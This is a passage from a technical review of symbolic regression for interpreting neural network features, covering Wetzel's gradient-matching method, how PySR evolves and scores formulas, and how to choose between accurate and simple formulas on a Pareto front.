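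All of these coordinates give the same predictions, so prediction error can't be used to choose between them. One practical reason to prefer a set is that its features have shorter formulas. Formula length is a reasonable guide to which features are easy to read, but a weaker guide to which are real.

### Why messages are mixtures of forces

Cranmer and colleagues sketch a mathematical argument for expecting the features of a graph network to be linear mixtures of physical quantities. The argument initially sets mass aside and assumes that the object function ψ perfectly predicts the total force on a particle with properties v, for any number of neighbours.

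With a single neighbour a, which exerts the force Fₐ and sends the message mₐ, the network must give

ψ(v, mₐ) = Fₐ

With two neighbours, the messages add up before they reach ψ, and the forces add up too:

ψ(v, mₐ + m_b) = Fₐ + F_b

Substituting the first equation into the second, once for each neighbour, gives

ψ(v, mₐ + m_b) = ψ(v, mₐ) + ψ(v, m_b)

So adding two messages always adds the corresponding outputs. The only continuous functions with this property multiply the message by a matrix, so ψ(v, m) = A(v)m, where the matrix A(v) may depend on the receiving particle. If the message has as many components as the force, A(v) is square. It must also be invertible, because otherwise the network couldn't produce forces in every direction. The message is therefore

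m = A(v)⁻¹F

which is a linear mixture of the true force's components.

The argument fails when the message is too wide. With 100 message components and a force in two dimensions, A(v) has two rows and 100 columns, so many different messages give the same force. The other 98 directions can contain anything without changing the force, just as the sine could be hidden in the features of a network with one output. This fits the 2020 results, in which the unrestricted networks' messages had almost no relation to the forces.

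A fixed number of neighbours can also leave an arbitrary constant in the fitted formula. Tan and colleagues trained only on systems of four particles, so every particle received exactly three messages. The pair function could therefore add a constant c to each message, and the object function could subtract 3c, without changing the predictions. Cranmer and colleagues likewise expect an arbitrary constant in their recovered formulas. Reading such a constant as a small extra force would be a mistake.

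### The missing mass

Because A(v) can depend on the receiving particle, the messages can be either forces or accelerations. This is why the recovered 1/r and 1/r² laws could omit that particle's mass. For example, a particle of mass 2 might have two neighbours of masses 3 and 5, both on the same side at a distance of 1, with the gravitational constant set to 1. If the messages are forces, they are 2 × 3 = 6 and 2 × 5 = 10, and dividing their sum by the particle's mass gives an acceleration of 8. If the messages are accelerations, they are 3 and 5, which also sum to 8. Both versions give the same acceleration for all masses and distances, so more acceleration data could never show which one is right.

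The printed formulas contain examples of both. For the 1/r² force in three dimensions, Cranmer and colleagues recovered this message from the narrow network:

m ≈ (0.021Δx − 0.077Δy)m₂/r³

Here m₂ is the mass of the sending particle. The simulated force is proportional to m₁m₂, so a message without m₁ is an acceleration. In the spring simulation, the force doesn't depend on mass, but the acceleration would contain 1/m₁. The recovered spring formula has no mass in it, so the message is a force. The message is also a force in the formula that Tan and colleagues recovered for charges, which contains q₁q₂ but no masses. In each case, the message took the form that doesn't need the receiving particle's mass. That form is the simpler function to learn, which may be why training produced it.

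The same kind of network can have messages that are forces in one simulation and accelerations in another. To tell which they are, one has to check whether the object function divides the summed message by m₁. The review *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* therefore goes too far when it attributes the success of this approach to "the inherent interpretability of vector messages as forces".

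### Quantities behind an unknown function

So far, the network has only scaled, mixed or shifted the quantity of interest, but it often distorts the quantity in a more complicated way. For example, a classifier that has to tell whether a point lies inside the circle x₁² + x₂² = 1 could compute x₁² + x₂², or the square root or cube of that, and compare the result with 1. It could also use an irregular, unnamed function, as long as the function keeps rising with distance from the centre.

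A unit may compute f(x) = p(g(x)), where g is the quantity of interest and p is an unknown invertible function. A formula for f would have to include p, which may not have a short formula even when g does.

Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, gets around p by using gradients. The gradient ∇f lists the slopes of f with respect to each input, and it points in the direction in which f rises fastest. By the chain rule,

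∇f(x) = p′(g(x)) ∇g(x)

Since p′(g(x)) is a single number, it changes only the length of the gradient, or reverses it if p is a decreasing function. Dividing each gradient by its length therefore removes p, apart from a possible sign. Wetzel then searches for a formula T whose normalised gradients match those of the unit, by minimising

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖ ∇f(xᵢ)/‖∇f(xᵢ)‖ − ∇T(xᵢ)/‖∇T(xᵢ)‖ ‖²

As an example, take a unit that computes f = tanh(3(x₁² + x₂²)), where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. Its gradient is

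∇f = 6(1 − f²)(x₁, x₂)

At the point (0.3, 0.4), f is tanh(0.75) ≈ 0.635 and its gradient is about (1.07, 1.43). Dividing the gradient by its length, 1.79, gives (0.6, 0.8). The candidate T = x₁² + x₂² has gradient (2x₁, 2x₂), which is (0.6, 0.8) at this point and already has length 1. The normalized gradients match here and everywhere else, so T can be found without finding the tanh or the 3.

The candidate T = x₁ + x₂ has the normalised gradient (0.71, 0.71) at every point. The squared difference between this and the unit's normalised gradient is only 0.02 at (0.3, 0.4), but it is 1.72 at (0.4, −0.3), where the unit's is (0.8, −0.6). The square root and the exponential of x₁² + x₂² would both match perfectly, but they are longer than x₁² + x₂², and the search favours short formulas.

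Matching gradients means that f and T have the same contours, but it does not guarantee that each is a function of the other. Wetzel offers a proof for regions without holes, but the proof needs a further condition because a contour can consist of separate pieces. Suppose T = x₁², and f equals x₁² where x₁ is positive and 2x₁² where it is negative. The normalised gradients agree everywhere, but f is not a function of T, because T is 1 at both x₁ = 1 and x₁ = −1, while f is 1 at the first point and 2 at the second.

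Gradient matching is older than its use on single units. In *AI Feynman 2.0*, Udrescu, Tan and colleagues (2020) trained a network on a table of data and looked for a simple function h with gradients parallel to the network's. They could then replace all the inputs with the single variable h(x) and search for the remaining function of one variable. Their score ignored the sign of the gradient.

### Wetzel's classifiers

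Wetzel tested the method on seven artificial classification problems with 10,000 points each. The networks had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Before taking gradients, Wetzel removed the final function that converts the output into a probability, and dropped the points where the network was more than 99.99% certain. The table compares the results for the first six problems with those from using the same search program to find a classification formula directly from the original data.

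| True rule | Formula from the network's gradients | Direct search |
|---|---|---|
| x₁² + 2x₂² > 1 | x₁² + 2x₂² | found |
| x₁² + 3x₁x₂ + 2x₂² > 5 | 0.712x₁ + x₂ | failed |
| x₁² + sin(x₂ + x₃) > 1 | x₁² + sin(x₂ + x₃) | found |
| exp(x₁ − x₂) − πx₃ > 1 | exp(x₁ − x₂) − 3.125x₃, after a transformation | found |
| x₁ exp(−½(x₂² + x₃²)) > 1/5 | x₁ exp(−0.479(x₂² + x₃²)) | failed |
| x₁x₂ / ((x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²) > 1 | x₁x₂ − (x₃ − x₄)² − (x₅ − x₆)² | failed |

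Wetzel counts four of the six as exact in form and the other two as very good approximations. The advantage over direct search may arise because a direct search learns only from points near its boundary or on the wrong side of it, whereas every point supplies a gradient.

Squaring the second result and dividing by 0.712² gives x₁² + 2.81x₁x₂ + 1.97x₂², which is close to the true expression. (Wetzel prints the formula with a minus sign in front of 0.712, but the squared version requires a plus.) When both inputs are positive, the true gradient hardly changes direction, so a linear formula can match it. A reader who saw only 0.712x₁ + x₂ could not tell that the rule was quadratic.

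The sixth formula has a subtraction where the true rule has a division. Wetzel suggests that the search found an approximation to the division. It is also possible that the network never learned to divide. A fraction with a positive denominator is greater than 1 exactly when the numerator minus the denominator is greater than 0, so both formulas classify the points in the same way. Training used only the class labels, which therefore do not favour the fraction over the subtraction.

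In the seventh problem, one class has x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ both above 1, and the other has both below 1, so either product alone is enough to classify every point. The direct search returned x₁x₂, but the gradient method returned x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. The network's output correlated strongly with that sum and only weakly with either product, so the direct search's formula describes the data well but is wrong about what the network computes.

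### Conserved quantities in Siamese networks

Patel and Wetzel (2025), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*, applied the method to Siamese networks that had no target values to predict. A Siamese network consists of copies of one network that share the same weights. They used three copies and gave each a different input, two of them a matching pair. Each copy turned its input into a single number, and training pulled the matching pair's numbers together and pushed the third away.

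For a moving particle, the matching inputs were its position and velocity at two moments on the same trajectory. The network therefore had to compute a quantity that stays constant along a trajectory and differs between trajectories, such as the energy. Any invertible function of the energy would work equally well, so the units could represent such a function instead of the energy itself.

Patel and Wetzel ran 12 experiments with physical systems and matrices, and report a correct expression in all of them. Five are shown here.

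| Quantity | True expression | Retrieved expression |
|---|---|---|
| Determinant of a 2 × 2 matrix | A₁₁A₂₂ − A₁₂A₂₁ | A₁₂A₂₁ − A₁₁A₂₂ |
| Energy on a spring | ½v² + ½x² | v² + x² |
| Energy with an added x⁴ term | ½v² + ½x² + ¼x⁴ | v² + x² + 0.513x⁴ |
| Energy with an added exponential | ½v² + ½x² + exp(x + 1) | v² + x² + exp(x + 1.684) |
| Angular momentum | x₁v₂ − x₂v₁ | x₂v₁ − x₁v₂ |

The reversed signs and missing factors of ½ are expected, because the method ignores the outer function. In the fourth row, doubling the true energy gives exp(x + 1.693), and the retrieved constant is very close to 1.693.

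The score of 12 out of 12 relied on some help from Patel and Wetzel. The search returns a list of formulas, and they picked the one closest to the known answer. They say that this formula often sits where the error drops most steeply. Someone with an unknown law could use that as a guide, but it might not identify the right formula every time. In some experiments, the network had learned only a polynomial approximation, which they fixed by sampling a wider range of inputs. They also had to steer the network towards the determinant, because it otherwise learned the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, which also stays constant under the transformation they used. They did this by giving all the matrices in each training example the same trace, so that the network couldn't use it to tell them apart.

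### What the gradient method gives up

By discarding p, the method loses the scale and shape of the unit's response. The formula x₁² + x₂² has the same contours as the tanh unit, but someone who put it into the network in the unit's place would get the wrong numbers. A classifier's threshold is lost too, and one has to fit it separately. Wetzel's remedy for an ordinary regression network is a second search. For the function

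G = a / (exp(bx₁ + c sin(dx₂)) + 1)

the gradients yield z = x₁ + (c/b) sin(dx₂), and a standard search can then find G as a function of z alone. With only one variable, that is usually a much easier problem. When the original function has just one input, though, the first search is useless. A normalised gradient in one dimension is always 1 or −1, so every increasing function looks the same.

The method also needs reliable gradients. The gradients of ReLU networks jump abruptly, so Wetzel used a smoother activation function called ELU. Where a unit levels off, its gradient is almost zero. At (1, 1), for example, the gradient of the tanh unit has a length of about 0.0002. Normalising such a small gradient magnifies any small irregularity in the network, which then counts as much as a strong gradient elsewhere.

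Finally, the method works on one number at a time, so it can't find a quantity that the network has spread over several units. Wetzel therefore recommends it for narrow layers and for units that don't mix several quantities. For the feature u₁ from the first example, it would return x₁² + x₂ without separating the two terms.

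## Running the symbolic search

Once the table of sampled inputs and feature values is ready, the researcher must choose which variables and operators the formulas may contain and how long they may be.

The particle experiments of Tan and colleagues are a typical case. The features were components of the message between two particles, and the settings were the same for every force:

| Setting | Value |
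|---|---|
| Sample | 5,000 random examples from held-out data |
| Variables | Δx, Δy, distance r, both masses, both charges |
| Operators counted as one node | +, −, ×, inv (which turns x into 1/x) |
| Operators counted as three nodes | exp, log |
| Size limit | 25 |
| Iterations | 7,000 |
| Time | about ten minutes on an Apple laptop processor |

### How PySR evolves formulas

PySR keeps several separate populations of formulas. The current defaults, listed in PySR's *API Reference*, are 31 populations of 27 formulas each. Within each population, the program repeats three steps:

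1. Draw 15 formulas at random and hold a tournament. The best formula wins 98% of the time, and otherwise the runner-up usually does.
2. Copy the winner and mutate the copy, for example by swapping an operator, adding or deleting a node, or changing a constant. About one time in 40, do a crossover instead, in which two winners exchange branches of their trees.
3. Put the new formula into the population in place of the oldest one.

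The search removes the oldest formula instead of the worst, so even a very good formula disappears from the population unless its copies keep winning tournaments. Cranmer adopted this rule to stop a population from specialising too early. The tournaments also penalise common sizes. If the search has recently produced many nine-node formulas, a nine-node formula needs a lower error to win, which keeps the search working on both short and long formulas.

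Each iteration consists of roughly a thousand of these steps in each population, after which PySR simplifies formulas (x + x + x becomes 3x), fits the constants in some of them, and lets a few good formulas migrate to other populations. Throughout the run, it keeps a list of the best formula found at each size, which it returns at the end for the researcher to choose from.

The default of 100 iterations produces about three million formulas, and Tan and colleagues ran 70 times as many iterations. The search has no clear stopping point. PySR's *Tuning and Workflow Tips* recommends letting final runs continue for up to a week, because a search that seems to have settled can still find a new family of formulas.

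### One formula through two mutations

Suppose the feature is the x-component of a spring force, h = Δx(1 − 1/r), and the table has only three rows:

| Δx | r | h |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.5 |
| −3 | 5 | −2.4 |

One of the formulas in the population is 0.76 · Δx, which already fits quite well. Two mutations and a round of constant fitting can turn it into the right answer:

| Step | Formula | Size | Mean squared error |
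|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Δx · 0.76 | 3 | 0.03 |
| Replace the constant with a subtraction | Δx · (1.2 − r) | 5 | 81 |
| Insert inv above r | Δx · (1.2 − inv(r)) | 6 | 0.19 |
| Fit the constant | Δx · (1 − inv(r)) | 6 | 0 |

The first mutation makes the error almost 3,000 times larger. A program that accepted only improvements would discard the resulting formula. PySR can keep it in the population for a while, but such a bad formula rarely wins a tournament, so most lines of descent like this one die out. The search compensates by trying millions of formulas, and it can also reach the same answer by other routes.

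After the second mutation, the formula has the right structure but about seven times the error of the one it started from, because one of its constants is 1.2 and should be 1. If PySR compared formulas without fitting their constants, it would rank 0.76 · Δx higher. PySR fits the constants with BFGS, a standard method that uses the slope of the error to adjust them all together. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025), which updated a large comparison of search programs called SRBench, found that this kind of constant fitting is common among the best performers.

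Simplifying expressions too often can harm the search. Cranmer gives the example of x·x − x·x. Simplifying it immediately would leave only 0, but if the program waits, the next mutation may change one x to y and produce x·x − x·y. PySR therefore applies many mutations before it simplifies.

### Variables that contain part of the answer

Giving the search Δx, Δy and r instead of the network's raw coordinates makes the formulas much shorter. For one network trained on the 1/r² force, the search found a message formula with 18 nodes. In raw coordinates, r² alone takes 15 nodes:

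(x₁ − x₂)(x₁ − x₂) + (y₁ − y₂)(y₁ − y₂)

The whole formula would have a size of about 50, twice the limit, and would need a square root, which was not among the operators.

With this help, some of the result comes from the researcher. By choosing these variables, Tan and colleagues had already decided that only relative positions matter, and that distance probably does. The search discovered how the force depends on distance, mass and charge. They also added 0.01 to r because the simulation's equations did, which nobody studying an unknown force would know to do.

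Leaving a variable out of the search can also affect the result. The network's inputs included the particles' velocities, but the search's variables did not. This did no harm here because none of the four forces depended on velocity. If the force had come from a damped spring, the search could not have found the damping, and its best formula might still have looked like a reasonable spring law. One check is to rerun the search with the omitted variables added and see whether the error drops.

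### Operators and size limits

A search can't find a formula that needs an operator it lacks, but it may find a good approximation. Without a sine operator, for instance, it can approximate sin x by x − x³/6. At x = 1, this gives 0.833 instead of 0.841, but at x = 3 it gives −1.5 instead of 0.14. If the sample contains only small values of x, you can't detect the problem from the error.

Each operator allowed in the search multiplies the number of candidate formulas, so PySR's tips recommend using as few as possible and avoiding any that duplicate others. Cosine is unnecessary if sine is available, because cos x = sin(x + 1.57), although this substitution adds two nodes to the formula. Some fields need their own operators, which users can define in PySR. For example, a force that stops abruptly at a certain distance needs a conditional operator that returns one value below a threshold and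 another above it.

Limiting the shape of formulas also shrinks the search. The tips include forbidding sines inside sines, which otherwise turn up frequently, and allowing only a single variable or constant as an exponent. The size limit should be a little above the expected size, such as 35 nodes for an expected 30, because the search often goes through longer formulas before finding a good one. Tan and colleagues counted each exponential or logarithm as three nodes, so that the search would use them only if they reduced the error enough to justify the extra length.

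### Querying the network where there are no data

A trained network can compute its features for any input, so the table can have as many rows as the researcher wants. But more rows slow the search, and the tips recommend about 1,000 for a large dataset. Being able to choose the inputs is more useful than being able to add rows, since the inputs can include ones for which nobody has measurements.

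In one favourable case, Tan and colleagues trained three physics-informed networks, each on ten data points and a differential equation. They then queried each network at 5,000 random points and ran PySR for 1,000 iterations, which took about five minutes per system.

| System | True solution | Recovered formula |
|---|---|---|
| Heat in one dimension | e^(−1.974t) sin(3.142x) | e^(−1.981t) sin(3.144x) |
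| Travelling wave | sin(3.142x) cos(2.105t) | sin(3.147x) cos(2.105t) |
| Damped oscillator | 1.005 e^(−2t) cos(19.90t − 0.100) | e^(−2.000t) cos(19.625t) |

In the heat and wave problems, one constant in the differential equation was unknown, and the network had to learn it along with the solution. The recovered formulas gave slightly more accurate estimates of the constant than the networks did. For example, the true heat diffusivity was 0.200, the network's estimate was 0.196, and the formula's was 0.201.

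The oscillator formula is missing the small phase shift of 0.100, and its frequency is 1.4% too low. The two errors are probably connected, because a lower frequency makes the oscillation lag, much as the phase shift does. When a formula leaves something out, the fit can adjust the remaining constants to compensate, so they may be poor estimates of the physical quantities they resemble.

The oscillator also shows the risk of querying a network outside the range of its training data. Its ten data points covered only the times from 0 to 0.361, while the queries ran from 0 to 1. The physics-informed network continued the oscillation past 0.361 because it was trained to satisfy the differential equation as well, but an ordinary network with the same layers and data failed to do so. Querying the ordinary network over the whole interval would have filled almost two thirds of the table with wrong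 values, and PySR would have fitted them along with the rest.

Errors in the equation used to train a physics-informed network tend to carry over to its outputs. If heat had been escaping through the sides of the rod and the equation left this out, the 5,000 queried values would tend to contain the same error, and the search could still return a neat formula. The experiment also used knowledge that isn't always available. Tan and colleagues already knew the laws and were looking for their solutions, and they allowed cosine only for the two systems whose solutions contain one.

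### What SINDy and SISSO assume

SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics) uses sparse regression, as the robot-arm study did, rather than evolving formulas. It writes the feature as a weighted sum of a few terms from a list that the user supplies, such as 1, x, y, xy and sin x. It is fast, and it always gives the same answer for the same data and settings, which PySR normally does not.

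But SINDy can only find weighted sums of the terms on its list. The heat formula above has two constants inside its functions, 1.981 and 3.144, so SINDy could find it only if someone had already listed that product with nearly those constants. A long list can still lack the right term. There are 120 products of up to three of the seven particle variables, counting repeats and a constant, and none of them is m₂Δx/r³.

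SISSO (sure independence screening and sparsifying operator) generates its own candidate expressions by combining the input variables with the allowed operators over a few rounds, which can produce a very large pool. It keeps the candidates that correlate best with the target, then looks for the best weighted sum of a small number of them. It therefore assumes that the feature is a weighted sum of a few short expressions. In its standard form, it fits only the weights of that sum and not any constants inside the expressions.

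This assumption suits many network features, because a unit that mixes several simple quantities computes such a sum. Yao, Reuter and Xu (2026), in *Graph Symbolic Distillation*, used SISSO to replace the learned functions inside graph networks for materials and molecules, one output at a time. Some of the models were very long, partly because they included linear correction terms as well as the formulas. The most accurate model for the energy with which molecules stick to metal surfaces kept 1,912 coefficients and correction terms and had a typical error of 0.23 electronvolts. Penalising the corrections cut that number to 801 but raised the error to 0.27, and the model needed further pruning before a person could read it.

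### How often a search finds a planted formula

Researchers test a search program by generating data from a known formula and checking whether the program finds it. *ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,000 formulas, which are kept secret so that nobody can tune a program to them. A program's answer counted as a recovery if it differed from the original formula only by an added constant or by a constant factor. At default settings, PySR recovered 29% of the formulas and gplearn, another evolutionary program, recovered 5%. Three other programs recovered none.

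Formula length made the biggest difference to recovery. On the AI Feynman equations, PySR found nearly all those with one to three operators and almost none with more than 13. The amount of data mattered far less. On 40 of the Feynman formulas, PySR's recovery rate rose only from 96.5% to 100% as the number of points per variable went from 5 to 80. So if a search on a network's feature fails, splitting the feature into simpler parts will probably help more than querying the network for more points.

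Noise makes formulas harder to recover, as *Synthesizing Physics Formulae with Transformers* (Wang, Bulitko and colleagues, 2026) shows on 99 of the Feynman formulas. A recovered formula counted as a success if its R² was at least 0.99 far outside the range of the training data. If a variable ran from 1 to 5 in training, the test would normally use values from 513 to 517. The noise level is the size of the random errors relative to the typical size of the output.

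| Program | No noise | Noise 0.01 | Noise 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PySR, 30-minute limit | 78% | 67% | 51% |
| PySR, 1-minute limit | 62% | 57% | 39% |
| Wang and colleagues' transformer, about 11 seconds | 57% | 58% | 26% |

The transformer is a network trained on millions of made-up formulas to write a formula directly from a table of data. TPSR, an older transformer-based method, fitted 97% of the noiseless problems within the training range but only 38% far outside it. With noise of 0.1, it fitted 90% within the range and under 5% far outside it. A close fit to the sampled points is therefore weak evidence that a program has found the right formula.

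A wrong formula can pass even a test on inputs far from the training data. Kahlmeyer and colleagues point out that x² and x² + log x are almost impossible to tell apart when x is large. At x = 500, the first is 250,000 and the logarithm adds about 6. *MOSAIC-SR* (2026) also reports accurate fits that miss the exact formula. On the Nguyen benchmark, a standard set of 12 short formulas, PySR and the paper's own transformer-guided program fitted equally many formulas accurately, but PySR found the exact formula for only 8.3% of the set and the paper's program for 75%.

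Programs guided by language models have some of the highest scores. *InsightSR* (2026) uses a language model to steer PySR and recovered 95% of the Feynman formulas exactly. But *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) notes that language models have probably seen these formulas during training. *LLM-SRBench* (2025) tries to prevent recall with 239 problems, some rearranged from known physics equations and the rest newly invented. The best system reached 31% when the benchmark came out. A year later, every method tested in *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* found the right formula in fewer than 10% of cases.

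Language models may still help with more than recall. On the rearranged equations, Wang and colleagues compared PySR with LLM-SR, a program in which a language model proposes formulas and revises them based on their errors. LLM-SR, using Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, passed the distant test on 61% of problems, while PySR passed on 50%. LLM-SR took about 2.2 hours per formula and PySR took 18 minutes. The comparison comes from a single run without noise.

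Cranmer's own benchmark has nine laws that scientists first found from measurements, such as Kepler's third law and the ideal gas law. Some of the datasets are historical, and Cranmer simulated the others with added noise. PySR found seven of the nine laws in all five of its runs, but never found Planck's law of thermal radiation or the Rydberg formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits. A run counted as a success if the true law appeared anywhere on the list of formulas, which is easier than having to pick the law from that list.

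None of these tests quite matches a search on a network's feature. The benchmarks add independent random errors to each point, and these tend to average out over a large sample. A feature always gives the same value for the same input, so it has no such random errors, but the network may have learned the underlying quantity slightly wrong. Neighbouring inputs then have similar errors, and querying more points doesn't average them out. If the size limit is generous, the search can keep reducing its error by adding terms that describe the network's mistakes.

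## Choosing between an accurate formula and a simple one

A search usually returns a list of formulas, ranging from a single constant to expressions near the size limit. The longer formulas have smaller errors, but only some of that improvement is real. Before a formula can replace a feature, a person or a rule has to pick one from the list.

### The Pareto front

One formula beats another if it is shorter and at least as accurate, or more accurate and at least as short. The Pareto front is the set of formulas that no other formula beats. Along the front, a more accurate formula always has more nodes.

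Tan and colleagues published a complete front for one message component of the pruned network trained on the 1/r² force in their particle experiments. In the table, a is a small constant that differs from row to row, and m₂ is the mass of the particle that sends the message. The loss is the mean squared difference between the formula and the message.

| Nodes | Formula | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
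| 1 | 0.08 | 0.0888 | – |
| 10 | a/(r(r + Δx)) + 0.08 | 0.0843 | 0.04 |
| 12 | aΔx/r³ + 0.08 | 0.0687 | 0.10 |
| 14 | am₂Δx/r³ + 0.08 | 0.0513 | 0.15 |
| 16 | am₂(Δx + Δy)/r³ + 0.08 | 0.0260 | 0.34 |
| 18 | am₂(Δx + 0.59Δy)/r³ + 0.08 | 0.0128 | 0.35 |
| 20 | a(m₂ + 0.06)(Δx + 0.59Δy)/r³ + 0.08 | 0.0125 | 0.01 |

Four more formulas, with 5 to 9 nodes, are left out here because they are hardly better than the constant. There are no formulas with 15, 17 or 19 nodes because the search found none that beat the shorter ones. The published table appears to have two misprints. The 18-node formula is missing the factor a, without which it has only 16 nodes, and a has the opposite sign in the 16-node formula from the rows around it.

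The loss of the best constant, 0.0888, is the variance of the message, so dividing another formula's loss by it gives the share of the variance that the formula leaves unexplained. This share is 29% for the 16-node formula and about 14% for the two longest. Even the best formula on the list therefore fits this network fairly loosely.

### The score

The last column of the table is the score that PySR uses to compare neighbours on the front. If a formula has loss L and complexity C, and the next shorter formula on the front has loss L′ and complexity C′, then

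score = −(ln L − ln L′) / (C − C′)

This is the fall in the logarithm of the loss for each added node. For the last three rows, it works out as follows:

- 16 nodes: ln(0.0513/0.0260)/2 = 0.680/2 ≈ 0.34
- 18 nodes: ln(0.0260/0.0128)/2 = 0.709/2 ≈ 0.35
- 20 nodes: ln(0.0128/0.0125)/2 = 0.024/2 ≈ 0.01

A score of 0.35 means that each extra node cuts the loss by about 30%. Because of the logarithm, halving a large loss counts the same as halving a small one, and the units of the feature don't affect the score. The 18-node formula has the highest score by a small margin.

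PySR has three settings for choosing a formula from these numbers. The "accuracy" setting takes the formula with the lowest loss, here the one with 20 nodes. The "score" setting takes the one with the highest score. The default, "best", first drops every formula whose loss is more than 1.5 times the lowest, then takes the one with the highest score among the rest. Here the cutoff is 1.5 × 0.0125 ≈ 0.019, so PySR drops the 16-node formula before comparing scores.

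The cutoff keeps the score from selecting a formula that is much less accurate than the best one. Suppose a front has losses of 1, 0.1 and 0.02 at 1, 3 and 9 nodes. The middle formula scores 1.15 and the last one 0.27, so the score alone would select the middle formula, which has five times the error of the last. But the cutoff can also make the choice worse. If the search had found a 25-node formula that followed the network's mistakes closely enough to bring the loss below 0.0085, the cutoff would have removed the 18-node formula as well. No rule of this kind is sure to select the correct formula, even when it is on the list. In a test on a language model's arithmetic, the rule selected another formula over the correct one more than once.

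One could instead add a fixed penalty λ for each node and minimise L + λC, as in the general statement of the problem at the start. This selects the 20-node formula if λ is below 0.00015, the 18-node formula if λ is between 0.00015 and about 0.0045, and the bare constant if λ is higher. No λ selects the 16-node formula, because any λ large enough to favour it over the 18-node formula favours the constant even more. Someone who ran the search with a single λ would never learn that the 16-node formula was nearly as good a choice by the score.

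### What separates 16 nodes from 18

Both formulas contain the inverse-square law, since dividing a displacement by r³ gives a direction divided by r², and in both the message is proportional to the sender's mass. They differ only in how they weight the two components of the force. With equal weights on Δx and Δy, the message measures the force along a line at 45° to the x-axis, while a weight of 0.59 on Δy changes that angle to about 31°.

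That angle has no physical meaning, because the mixing is arbitrary. A physicist who wanted only the force law would learn the same thing from either formula. The 14-node formula would also be enough, although it explains 42% of the variance. The extra accuracy matters to someone who plans to put the formula back into the network, because the wrong angle doubles the squared error there.

The step from 18 to 20 nodes does change the physics, because the factor m₂ + 0.06 means that a particle with no mass would still exert a force. This step rightly gets a poor score.

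### Held-out error and description length

A long formula may fit the sampled inputs and fail on others, so it helps to measure each formula's error on inputs that the search never used. This check misses formulas that reproduce the network's mistakes, because the feature values for the new inputs come from the same network. Comparing with real data would expose those mistakes, but often nobody has measured the quantity that a hidden feature represents.

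Description length puts the formula and its errors on one scale, measured in bits. Imagine sending the table of feature values to a colleague who already has the inputs. You could send a formula, followed by a correction for every row. A longer formula takes more bits but leaves smaller corrections, and the best formula is the one with the smallest total. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, reducing the loss from L₁ to L₂ over n rows saves about

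(n/2) log₂(L₁/L₂) bits

Tan and colleagues ran their searches on 5,000 rows. Going from 16 to 18 nodes adds a multiplication and a constant, which take about 40 bits to describe if the constant is stored at ordinary precision, but it shortens the description of the data by roughly 2,560 bits. Going from 18 to 20 nodes adds a plus sign and another constant, which also take about 40 bits, and shortens the description of the data by about 85. The 20-node formula, in which massless particles exert a force, therefore has the shortest total description length of the three.

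With 1,000 rows, the last step would save only 17 bits and the 18-node formula would be selected, so the choice depends on how many times the network was queried. This is sensible for real measurements, because more data with independent errors justify a more detailed formula. But a network's errors are not independent, so extra queries make the evidence for the longer formula look stronger than it is.

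### Units and special cases

Physical formulas also have to be dimensionally consistent. If the user supplies units for the input variables, PySR adds 1,000 to the loss of any formula that isn't, such as one that adds a distance to a mass. This test is weaker for a feature than for a measured quantity, because a feature has no units of its own and the user can assign it any. By default, constants can have units too, so m₂ + 0.06 passes if 0.06 is treated as a mass. A stricter setting allows only pure numbers as constants.

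Special cases often reveal more. Among their successful reconstructions, Tan and colleagues list this formula, which came from the network with the L1 penalty on the same force:

message ≈ m₂(Δx + Δy + 0.435)/r³

If the sender moves to the opposite side of the receiver, Δx and Δy change sign and the force should exactly reverse, but in this formula it doesn't. The bracket is 2.435 when both displacements are 1 and −1.565 when both are −1. The object function can subtract a harmless constant, but it can't subtract this unwanted term, which changes with m₂ and r. The formula has the right general shape, but a reader who knows that forces reverse in this way can delete the 0.435 with some confidence, whatever the effect on the loss.

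Rejecting every formula that breaks an expected symmetry is only safe when we know which symmetries hold. For an unfamiliar system, nobody may know this, and the test could reject a correct formula that shows an expected symmetry doesn't hold.

### Why counting nodes says little about understanding

Tan and colleagues point out that sin(sin x) has the same complexity as x + 2. Both have three nodes, but x + 2 is much easier to picture. The count also depends on which operators are available. With a cube operator, r³ takes two nodes instead of five, so the 18-node message formula would have 15 nodes and still mean the same thing.

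PySR's *Features and Options* describes adjustable weights for constants and variables as well as operators. Users can also replace the whole complexity measure with a custom function.

These weights can change which formula wins. Suppose that constants count as two nodes, on the grounds that an unexplained number is harder to interpret than a variable. The 14- and 16-node formulas contain two constants each and the 18-node formula contains three, so their complexities become 16, 18 and 21. The middle formula's score stays at 0.34, but the longest one's falls from 0.35 to 0.709/3 ≈ 0.24. The highest score now belongs to the formula with equal weights on Δx and Δy. PySR's default rule would still select the other one, but only because of the cutoff at 1.5 times the lowest loss. (A new search with these weights might also return a different list.)

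There is no correct weight for a constant, and a choice that depends on that weight is little evidence of which formula is easier to understand. It is more useful to ask whether a reader can tell, without doing a calculation, what happens when one variable changes. In m₂Δx/r³, doubling the mass doubles the message. If an expression has a root inside a logarithm inside a fraction, the reader may need a computer to work out the effect, even if the expression has fewer nodes. Yao and colleagues criticize short formulas with nested nonlinear operators for much the same reason.

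### Twelve formulas for a catalyst

An expert's judgement can replace, or at least supplement, the node count. In *Neural Network-Guided Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Descriptor Discovery in Perovskite Catalysts*, Xian, Wang and Yan (2025) studied oxide perovskites, crystals that can speed up the production of oxygen from water. They wanted a formula for the voltage each material needs to drive the reaction, since a better catalyst needs a lower voltage. They had 18 materials for training and 5 for validation.

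Xian and colleagues used the neural network only to decide which inputs mattered. They shuffled the values of one input at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. The three inputs that mattered most were the tolerance factor t and the octahedral factor μ, which describe how well ions of different sizes fit together, and the radius R_A of one of the ions. The researchers then gave these inputs and the combinations μ/t, μ/R_A and R_A·t to the evolutionary program gplearn, and fitted formulas to the measured voltages rather than to the network's predictions.

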